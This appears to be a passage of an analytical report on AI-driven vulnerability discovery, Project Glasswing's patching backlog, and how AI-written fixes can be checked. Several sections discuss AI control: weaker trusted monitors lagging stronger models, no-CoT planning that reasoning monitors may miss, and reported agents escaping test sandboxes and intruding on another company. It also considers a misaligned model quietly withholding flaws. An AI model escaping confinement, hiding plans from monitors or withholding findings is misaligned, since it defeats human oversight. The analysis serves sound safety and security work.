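*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on tasks it had to solve without writing out intermediate steps. Its 50% time horizon, the length of task by human working time that it completes half the time, was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had earlier estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is rough because its performance was close to the top of what the tests could measure. But if it is even approximately right, supervisors who read a model's reasoning may see no sign of a plan that would take a person 15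 minutes to work out.

The new model can also do more damage. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the same rating it gave GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The timing is sensible because a check done only before public release would have come too late to prevent the break-ins of 2026, which happened during tests.

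### Anthropic's "low" rating

Anthropic views its own recent model more favourably. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model in September, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". This does not directly contradict the evidence about OpenAI's models, since it concerns a different model. The rating also does not imply that Opus 5.5 is aligned, because safeguards can keep the risk low even if the model has some unwanted tendencies.

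The rating has had limited independent support. METR tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days before its release, but METR's summary (2026) covers only the model's effect on AI research, not its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. In a later report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

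Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies still decide whether to grant such access, and that the arrangement falls well short of the independence expected of bank examiners. Anthropic's own "low" rating is still evidence, since the company knows far more about its model than outsiders do, but alignment tests are not yet reliable enough to confirm it.

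### Supervising with last year's models

How much a trusted model can contribute as a supervisor depends on how far it lags behind the model it watches. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of nearly 16 points a year. Other estimates of the yearly gain range from Epoch's 14 points to 16.4 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If only models about a year old count as trusted, the supervisor is roughly 15 points behind the model it watches.

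Naam's rule of thumb is that, among the models METR measured, about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Fifteen points would be three doublings, or a factor of eight, so a supervisor that could reliably handle half-hour tasks would be checking a model that could reliably handle four-hour ones. The rule comes from benchmark tasks and may not hold for reviewing work, which is often easier than doing it. The supervisor's lower capability matters little where a computer can check the result, but it matters most where the supervisor would have to follow the whole line of thought.

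The real gap may be larger than public scores suggest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz relays the point that AI companies have internal models more powerful than any they have released. A company would probably turn to those models first for alignment research or its own security work, and a trusted model would have to keep up with them.

A model does not become trusted just because it is old. *AIs at the current capability level may be important*, an essay on planning safety research, considers it plausible that developers will be unable to build much stronger models that they are confident are not scheming. It expects trusted models to improve a good deal, but with less confidence if AI develops quickly. One reason to trust a weak model is that it cannot plan much without writing the plan down. If Astra can already do half an hour's work without writing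 out its reasoning, developers may still not trust it in late 2027. The best trusted model would then stay near the level of GPT-5, and at the present rate the gap would grow to about 30 points.

### Whether the ceiling has been passed

This evidence could mean that some models are already above the ceiling when they have certain kinds of access. Agents with strong hacking skills, a route to the internet and many copies working together escaped a test and broke into another company's computers, and the developer took a week to recognise them as its own. No incident came close to a catastrophe, so none proves that existing safeguards would fail to prevent one, but the agents do not appear to have been trying to cause one. The safeguards failed to stop hundreds of agents that were trying to learn about a scoring system, so they offer little assurance against agents trying to stay hidden or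 spread.

Some researchers are more worried than this reading implies. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board and speaking personally, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. The magazine describes the idea of a government falling so soon as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, and says most of them expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

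The other reading is that the ceiling has not been passed for confined work. An AI has few ways to use its hacking skill if it runs on a computer with no outside connection and its only output is a proof about a program, which another program checks. Anthropic's breaches do not count against this reading, because misconfiguration had left the outside world accessible. The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case. OpenAI also believed that its agents were isolated, so a developer's description of an environment as confined is not enough to show that it is.

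These readings are compatible, because how capable a model people can control depends on how much access it has. The evidence supports using the strongest models where people have independently tested the confinement and can check everything that leaves it, but not giving them open network access for hours at a time while relying on a monitor that is a year behind them. Much of the work people would most like to delegate, such as running experiments on a company's own computers, falls between these two cases. The model needs real access to be useful there, and the outcome depends on how well that company has built and tested its safeguards.

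## Vulnerability patching from discovery to installed fix

Vulnerability patching is the only one of the four tasks that AI companies have already attempted on a large scale. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner did not allow, such as reading private data or taking over the machine. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which the company and about 50 partners use its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for vulnerabilities.

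Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives running totals for its search of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. It listed 37,966 findings by 2 November. The security vendor VulnCheck, in a critical analysis titled *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 that Anthropic's more detailed public ledger marked as fixed, about 0.6% of the dashboard total. Both numbers need careful reading, but the gap between finding and fixing is real, and most of it arises at steps where the work waits for people.

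| Step | What an AI can do | Access it needs | What waits for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Read code, suggest flaws, test them | A copy of the code and an isolated test machine | Choosing what to scan |
| Validation | Reproduce the flaw, often with a working attack | The same | Confirming that the flaw is real and matters |
| Removal of duplicates | Compare findings | The list of findings | Coordination between rival finders |
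| Disclosure | Draft the report | The finding itself | Setting deadlines, replying |
| Writing the fix | Draft a patch | A copy of the code and its tests | Design choices and review |
| Acceptance | Comment on the patch | None, unless it approves patches itself | The maintainer's decision |
| Release | Adapt the patch to older versions | None, unless it publishes the release | Deciding which versions to support |
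| Installation | Test and schedule updates | Control of working machines | Approving changes and downtime |

### Discovery and validation

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes one such system, an agent now called Codex Security. The agent first reads all of a project's code and builds a threat model, an account of what the program is supposed to protect. It then checks the project's history and each new change for flaws. When it finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger it in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from other systems. None of this requires access to anyone's working computers. Projects that sign up for Anthropic's scanning service supply a test environment with no internet connection, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026).

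Current models are clearly capable enough for this step. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) calls it trivial for non-experts to use AI either to find real flaws or to produce convincing reports of flaws that do not exist.

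Somebody therefore has to tell the two apart. Anthropic passes findings to six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. More than 31,000 were still waiting for review. Anthropic said in October that people had reviewed about 6,000 findings over six months, or roughly 1,000 a month. VulnCheck's counts show nearly 12,000 new findings between early September and early November, or nearly 6,000 a month. At those rates the backlog grows by about 5,000 a month. Clearing it would take more than two and a half years even if the models found nothing else.

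Anthropic responded on 8 October by launching OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings directly to projects that want them, without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) notes that this speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code. Professional testers had examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other reports or known issues, and one was invalid.

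Maintainers' experience has varied. The cryptography project wolfSSL found only two false reports among 74, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, another cryptography project, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's raw reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports that came with a working attack, since an engineer can verify those immediately.

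Results at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were much worse. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports by 6 November. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. VulnCheck lists the remaining nine as awaiting assessment, so curl had rejected 19 of the 25 reports it had reached a verdict on. Yet in October Stenberg had credited the scanner with helping to find one of curl's most serious vulnerabilities in years. A project might accept 19 mistaken reports in exchange for one such discovery, but someone still has to read all 20 to find it.

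Anthropic's 94.2% "true positive" rate contradicts curl's rejections less than it seems to, because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that a maintainer would decline to fix, such as a real bug in code that no attacker can reach. Severity ratings show a similar pattern. The outside firms agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 88% of 1,868 cases. But in September, VulnCheck's researcher Garrity (2026) compared Claude's ratings with those of maintainers, where both existed, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The two comparisons cover different findings, but they suggest that outside experts cannot fully replace the judgement of people who know the program.

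### Duplicates and the dispute over what is fixed

The public ledger held 7,349 entries in November. Most contain little more than a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered the details. Anthropic had marked 1,654 entries as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Poireault, relaying Garrity's analysis, describes the remaining 5,276 as validated, unique vulnerabilities. The 217 fixes would be about 4% of them.

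"Validated" is too strong a word for the 5,276 findings. Nobody has yet rejected them, but some will probably turn out to be false. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, and it sent 3,225 of those without an independent check.

The rise in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600, shows that Anthropic was slow to remove repeats among its own findings. VulnCheck also treats the rise as confirmation that other people find flaws while Anthropic's reports sit in a queue, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of the company's own. There is better evidence that separate teams find the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw for which another company, AISLE, had supplied a fix well before Anthropic's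 report. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that Linux founder Linus Torvalds complained in May that the kernel's private security mailing list had become nearly impossible to manage because people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

The most important disagreement is over the number of fixes. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while VulnCheck counted 202 from the ledger. Two months later, the figures were 629 and 217. VulnCheck concludes that fixes have stalled because its count rose by only 15, but the dashboard total rose by 208.

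Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared, and its published definitions do not fully explain why the totals differ. Delays may explain some of the gap, since Anthropic updates the ledger in batches and withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) had already complained in June that the company released too little detail for outsiders to understand why so few flaws had patches, and that complaint still seems fair.

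In May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or about 6%, according to the totals that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic's figures show that the share had risen to about 12% by November, which is still low.

Either count of fixes could understate or overstate how many flaws have been fixed in practice. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for such patches and may miss some. The dashboard also leaves out most of what Glasswing's partners do with their own products. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, that partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in a month, but it did not say how many they had fixed. On the other hand, these statistics count a flaw as patched once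 a repair exists, and Anthropic cautions that users may not have widely installed the repair.

### Disclosure on a shorter clock

People who find a flaw usually tell the maintainers privately and publish the details after 90 days, whether or not a fix exists. They are now shortening that period because they expect attackers to discover the same flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers, will cut it to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Anthropic will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others from January 2027.

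Even these deadlines apply only if the flaw stays secret. Details of serious flaws in PHP and Java, two technologies that run much of the web, leaked in October and November before the planned announcements, and their developers had to rush out fixes.

A short deadline puts pressure on maintainers who may already have too much work. By May, several had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. OSS Scanner partly avoids this problem because its unreviewed findings carry no deadline. A 90-day period may begin only if Anthropic later validates the finding. But a flaw without a deadline can remain unpatched indefinitely, and an attacker may use a model to find it in the meantime.

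### Writing the fix and getting it accepted

Models can draft patches as well as reports. *Claude Security*, Anthropic's product page for its commercial scanner, describes how Claude writes a targeted patch and prepares it for review. Nothing goes into use until a person approves it. A draft can break the program it is meant to repair, and it is a separate question whether people can verify that a fix is correct.

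How fast fixes appear depends heavily on who owns the code. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy access to. Over a somewhat longer period, open-source maintainers patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them, most of which the stronger Mythos Preview had found. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 2,100 may include many minor flaws. Still, Anthropic's explanation is plausible. A company can fix its own code when it likes, while an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer to work through someone else's report.

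Those volunteers have much more to read than they did a year ago. The OpenSSL team told Infosecurity Magazine in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Stenberg ended curl's paid rewards for bug reports in January because the project was getting so many poor AI-generated ones. Since the spring, maintainers have struggled mainly with having so many reports that are worth reading.

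Many important projects have a single maintainer, often unpaid. Phil Estes, an Amazon engineer, told the journalist Eoin Higgins that the tricky part is getting existing projects to accept a fix, because open source has always relied on trust between people. The xz backdoor shows why maintainers should be careful, since a trusted contributor planted it. An AI that could accept its own patches would eliminate the wait for a maintainer's approval, along with the last human check before the code reaches millions of machines.

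### Release and installation

A fix in a project's main code does not protect people who run an older release. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, interviews a researcher at Orca Security who looks for flaws that maintainers have fixed in the main code but not in the release they distribute. He reports thousands of cases. Usually the maintainers know that the change fixes a vulnerability, but copying it into each supported release is manual work that small teams neglect. The fix is public, so attackers can read it and learn how to exploit the unpatched release. AI could do much of the copying, though a maintainer still has to decide which versions to support.

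OpenJDK, the project on which most Java software depends, released a fix for the Java flaw, known as Java4Shell, on 17 November. GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026) reports that two days later, Ubuntu and Amazon's version of Linux had fixed packages. Debian had a fixed package only in its development version, Red Hat's main product had none, and an older version of Alpine Linux would get none because its Java packages were no longer supported. Where a fixed package existed, administrators had to install it and restart every Java process, or rebuild and redeploy the packaged applications that contained Java.

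Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's had found organisations typically take three months to patch even vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting.

They also have reason to hesitate. According to Reuters, as Hackaday relays it, experts and US officials think rushed patches caused a recent run of outages at airlines, banks and workplaces. A worldwide failure of Microsoft 365 in November began with a fix the company had installed on its network servers in July. The fix contained an error that got worse on newer machines with more processor cores. It caused no visible trouble for over three months, until Microsoft moved extra traffic onto the servers while some capacity was offline. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Installing patches in stages protects well against faults that appear quickly, but it would probably not have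 caught this one.

### Gold Eagle, Daybreak and the industry coalitions

Governments and companies have begun to add staff and coordination at the steps where work piles up. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the programme is intended to become a clearinghouse that receives reports of vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure and gets them patched, but gives no count of flaws repaired through it.

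The same article covers five industry projects, which IBM, the Linux Foundation and others announced within about two months:

- Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, has $5 billion and 20,000 engineers behind it. Customers submit flaws, and Red Hat writes a fix for the exact version they use and delivers a signed, finished program.
- Athena, led by the security company Chainguard, pools flaws that its members find with restricted programmes such as Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Chainguard repairs them privately, and members receive the fixed versions before public disclosure.
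- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, is building a shared response team and a standard disclosure process for open-source projects. Anthropic and OpenAI are both partners.
- OSERA is an alliance formed by a financial-industry forum within the Linux Foundation.
- The Open Secure AI Alliance comes from the chip company NVIDIA.

Chainguard reported in early July that, by its own count, Athena had processed over 40,000 vulnerabilities, 42% of them critical or high in severity. Processed vulnerabilities have not necessarily been fixed, nor the fixes installed. Results for OpenAI's programme are harder to separate out, partly because its findings go into shared pools like Athena's, but the programme's researchers discovered the serious PHP flaw that leaked in October.

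Lightwell's approach seems the most promising for installation because it moves the work from volunteers to paid engineers and gives customers something they can use directly. Private repairs protect Athena's members early but leave everyone else exposed until the original project releases its own fix.

### The same skill finds flaws and exploits them

The most useful vulnerability report contains a working attack, so a model that is very good at writing these reports can also break into computers. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team found that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. A published patch also helps attackers by showing which code was faulty. Project Zero now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that exploitation begins as soon as a patch appears.

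Anthropic has mainly responded by restricting who can use its strongest models. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that since August, business customers have received the results of scans by Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. The company also committed $35 million in credits for open-source security. Restricting access makes misuse by customers harder, but it does nothing about a misaligned model, and it will matter less once other developers have similarly capable models. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to have them soon.

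An AI too weak to hack would also be too weak to find the flaws, so people have to control it by limiting its access. Searching for flaws, reproducing them and drafting patches require the most skill from the AI but the least access. It can do all three in a sealed test environment, with a person or a simple program checking what comes out. Accepting and installing patches involve power over working systems, and these steps are slow mainly because people have limited time and good reasons for caution. A more capable AI would help little there unless people also gave it authority to act.

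The July break-ins happened during tests of hacking skill, in environments that the developers believed they had isolated. Even with tight confinement, a misaligned model might report most of the flaws it finds and withhold a few. Inspecting its reports would not reveal the omission. A second model's scan might, unless it overlooked the same flaws. The backlog is also dangerous, because one company's records of tens of thousands of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to an intruder or to a misaligned AI working inside that company.

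### Whether mass patching would be decisive

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* expresses hope for "a permanent advantage for defenders". A reasonable argument for this is that much of the world's software depends on a few shared components, so a single repair can protect many machines. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker convincingly impersonate a bank's website. wolfSSL has since fixed it.

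VulnCheck doubts that most of the flaws matter so much. It traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck's overall count for 2026 is about 1,363 exploited flaws among 100,000, so one would expect about six in a group of 442. This is weak evidence either way, because the statistics don't distinguish flaws that maintainers repaired before any attacker learned of them from flaws that nobody would ever have used.

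A better test would be whether serious flaws are running out. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws in a program and an independent search finds 80, including 40 that the first also found. Since the first search found half of the flaws in the second, it probably found about half of all the flaws that such searches can find, which puts the total at about 200. Repeating this after each round of repairs would show whether the total was falling. The estimate would be too low if both searches tended to find the same flaws, which is likely. There is little sign so far that flaws are running out. Project Zero says it finds several vulnerabilities a week in programs where it once found a few a year.

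Patches also reach some systems much better than others. In October attackers forced the refrigeration at around 700 French supermarkets into defrost. VulnCheck later published 14 vulnerabilities in one of the four families of controllers involved, each of which gives an attacker complete control of the device. The product also has a built-in master password. Such flaws are easy to find, but someone has to produce an update for each kind of device and install it on every unit, and some manufacturers no longer support what they sold.

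Other weaknesses lie outside the code. One of Glasswing's partner banks nearly lost $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Mythos Preview helped stop the transfer, but no software patch would have prevented the deception. When attackers inserted malicious code into a service that 178 organisations used on their websites, only 24 of the affected sites had a standard browser protection set strictly enough to block it. The rest needed better configuration or a different protection.

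Mass patching is therefore most likely to be decisive where a few capable organisations maintain the software and can install fixes quickly. That includes major browsers, cloud services and the data centres that run advanced AI, so patching could make it considerably harder for a misaligned model to escape from its developer's servers. It would do less to stop an escaped model from finding other machines to run on, because the model could look for machines that nobody updates and would need only a small fraction of them.

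## How AI-written fixes and rewritten code can be checked

Suppose a program receives messages that begin with a number, *n*, giving the length of the text that follows. The program copies *n* bytes of text into a space that holds 64, without first checking that they fit (a bounds check). An attacker who sends a message with *n* = 500 can therefore overwrite whatever the program keeps next to that space in memory. An AI proposes a one-line fix that rejects the message if *n* is greater than 64.

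The fix is incomplete, though it looks right. If *n* is 40 and the sender supplied only five bytes of text, the program copies those five bytes and then the 35 bytes that lie beyond them, which may include somebody's password. A similar mistake caused Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw disclosed in 2014. Whether anyone notices the mistake depends on how they check the fix.

### Rerunning the attack

The quickest check is to send the malicious message again, which takes seconds. If the program no longer crashes, the fix blocks that message, but a fix that rejected only messages with *n* = 500 would also pass. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) applied a stricter version to 23 AI-written patches. The attack had to work on the original program, fail on the patched one, and work again once the patch was removed. This makes it unlikely that the attack failed for an unrelated reason. All 23 patches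 passed, but according to the paper, this does not measure general correctness.

Checking only whether a patch stops the original crash can miss many faulty repairs. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 11 AI agents try to repair 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, then applied progressively stricter tests. On average, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original crash, but the agents properly solved only 45.3% of the tasks.

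| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Also stops related attacks | Also preserves normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The benchmark's flaws were chosen because their causes lie some distance from where the program crashes, so agents would probably do better on ordinary flaws. The most common mistake was to add a bounds check or similar guard where the program crashed without fixing the cause. For example, in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, one part of the program packed data wrongly and another part crashed when reading it. An agent added a check to the second part, which stopped the reported crash, but other routines still crashed on the same badly packed data, and some inputs now produced wrong answers without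 any warning.

### Regression tests and fuzzing

Regression tests are a project's stored examples of correct behaviour, which developers rerun after each change to see whether it broke anything. Running them usually takes a few minutes of computing if the project already has them. A fix that refused every message would stop the attack but fail the first test that sent a normal message. The tests can miss damage to behaviour that nobody thought to test. For example, an agent in the *PatchBench* study stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

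METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgement. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have refused about half of those that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests for one particular solution, and these tests reject other working solutions.

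Fuzzing means automatically generating huge numbers of inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. It would probably expose the leak in the example, because a fuzzer would soon try a message that declares a length of 40 bytes but contains only five. *PatchBench* ran two kinds of fuzzer for ten minutes per flaw. The kind that started from the original attack found a median of 33 new inputs that triggered the same flaw, compared with four for the undirected kind.

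The benchmark also compared each patched program's output on harmless inputs with the output of a correctly repaired version. This caught many errors that the other checks missed, but maintainers rarely have a correct version to compare with. They can use the unpatched program instead, although a good fix may need to change its behaviour. Even after all these checks, manual review found that about 7% of the accepted patches from two agents only partly fixed the cause. Fuzzing is also a weak defence against sabotage, since random inputs may never trigger behaviour hidden behind a rare condition.

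### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest trial of automatic repair so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source programs. Most of these vulnerabilities were newly written so that the models could not have memorised the fixes. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

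Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. DARPA's figure of about $152 per task covers any success, not only patches. Demonstrating that a flaw exists or correctly judging a bug report also counts, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws, though much of that money went to finding flaws and to different teams repairing the same ones.

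Experts examined the patches by hand afterwards. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that 16% and 21% of the patches from the two top-placed teams were wrong. They also ran two simpler agents on the same flaws. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong on inspection. Some of these wrong patches limited how many times a faulty loop could run without correcting the loop. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges.

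People also write faulty patches. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches were defective: 7% did not fully fix the flaw and 5% introduced a new one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI patches because no maintainer had reviewed them, but it still suggests that automatic checks alone do not yet bring AI patches up to the usual standard.

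### Review by a person or another model

A reviewer can check things that no stored test covers, such as whether 64 is the right limit and whether another function reads the same messages. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too laborious for modern backlogs. In the study of the DARPA final, checking 110 patches took two person-weeks, or roughly three-quarters of an hour each, while the cheaper of the two agents cost a little over $2 in language model use for each patch that passed the automatic checks.

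Having an expert review each patch is expensive compared with writing it, but not compared with the value of secure software. Project Glasswing was producing nearly 6,000 findings a month in the autumn of 2026. At 45 minutes per patch, 28 full-time experts could review a patch for each finding, though maintainers would still need to accept the patches.

AI review is far cheaper and much less reliable. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 AI-written patches that had all passed a benchmark's tests, although 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong patches at its high-effort setting and 67% at low effort. A review by Opus cost about nine cents on average. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a tool of this kind, which makes the unflattering result more believable.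 But the standard may have been too strict, because the original bug reports may not have required the behaviour that 32 of the 55 wrong patches lacked.

Across all settings, the models rejected only about 9% of the correct patches, so a rejection is worth taking seriously, but an approval is less informative. Suppose 100 of 600 patches are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 45% of the wrong ones and 91% of the correct ones. It will approve 500 patches, of which 45 are wrong. The share of wrong patches falls only from 17% to 9%.

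Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the three, accepted 51% of the wrong patches at high effort, not much more than Opus. This is encouraging for supervision by weaker, trusted models, which may review small changes almost as well as stronger ones. However, these patches contained honest mistakes. Shen, Zhang and Wang cite another experiment in which an AI judge was right only 55.4% of the time about security patches designed to deceive it.

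### Proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine to check the proof, that a program meets its specification. In the example, let *m* be the number of bytes of text that actually arrived. A reasonable specification has two parts:

- If 0 ≤ *n* ≤ 64 and *n* ≤ *m*, the program stores exactly the first *n* bytes and changes nothing else.
- Otherwise, it rejects the message and changes nothing.

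The AI's fix can't be proved correct, because *n* = 40 and *m* = 5 is a counterexample. Once the AI adds the condition *n* ≤ *m*, it can prove that the program behaves correctly for every possible message. No amount of fuzzing could establish this, because a 64-byte text alone has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible contents.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic, regardless of who wrote it or why. A misaligned AI could refuse to produce a proof, but it could not get an invalid one accepted unless the checker had a bug. People therefore don't need to trust the AI, but they do need to trust the checker, the specification, and the assumptions that connect the proof to a real computer, such as the assumption that the compiler translates the program correctly.

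The checker is the easiest of these to trust. Its core can be small, many people use the same one, and a second checker written by another team can confirm the result. The specification is harder to trust, because a proof doesn't show whether people specified the right thing. If the specification had required only that the program never write outside its 64-byte space, the leaky fix would have met it, and so would a program that rejected every message.

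People have to check the specification themselves. They can test it on programs they know are wrong, such as the original program, the leaky fix and the one that rejects everything. A good specification rules out all three. An AI can write the first draft of the specification, but if the AI might be misaligned, somebody else must decide what the program is supposed to do.

Formal proof works well for a message reader and gets harder as programs grow. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, completed a proof that covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years, including the work on tools. In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington examined three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, which arose where the verified code relied on false assumptions about its surroundings. AI should greatly reduce the work of writing proofs,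 since a failed attempt wastes only computing time. It helps less with deciding whether the specification and the assumptions are right.

### Replacing unsafe code wholesale

Rewriting C and C++ code in Rust may be a better approach than finding missing bounds checks one at a time. C and C++ leave memory safety to the programmer, and Microsoft and Google have each attributed about 70% of serious vulnerabilities in some of their main products to memory errors. Rust, a newer language, adds bounds checks automatically, and its compiler rejects many other memory errors. The compiler works somewhat like a proof checker that enforces one modest specification, memory safety, on all code in the safe part of the language.

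The Great Refactor, a 2025 proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust by 2030, at a cost of about $100 million. DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) funds research on automating such translation and aims to match the quality of code a skilled Rust programmer would write.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a smaller rewrite. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In May 2026 he supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time as they translated the code into Rust. The translation took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic owns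 Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source, but much of the work is public.

One copy of Claude wrote each piece, and at least two others looked for faults in it, seeing the change but not the reasoning behind it. The new program then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

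By July he knew of 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. The rewrite had also fixed 128 bugs that were in the old version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices, though it had not yet had a regular release.

Several of the 19 errors came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line inside a debugging check did necessary work, which was lost because Rust removes such checks from the finished program. In another, the translation copied a mistake that let the old program run past the end of a list, and a setting that was too small in the new version made it possible to trigger the mistake. Rust stopped the program when this happened, whereas the old version for Mac and Linux would have written past the end of the list.

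This case also shows the limits of using the old program as the specification. A proof that the two versions behaved identically would have certified the old mistake as correct.

### What one person can review

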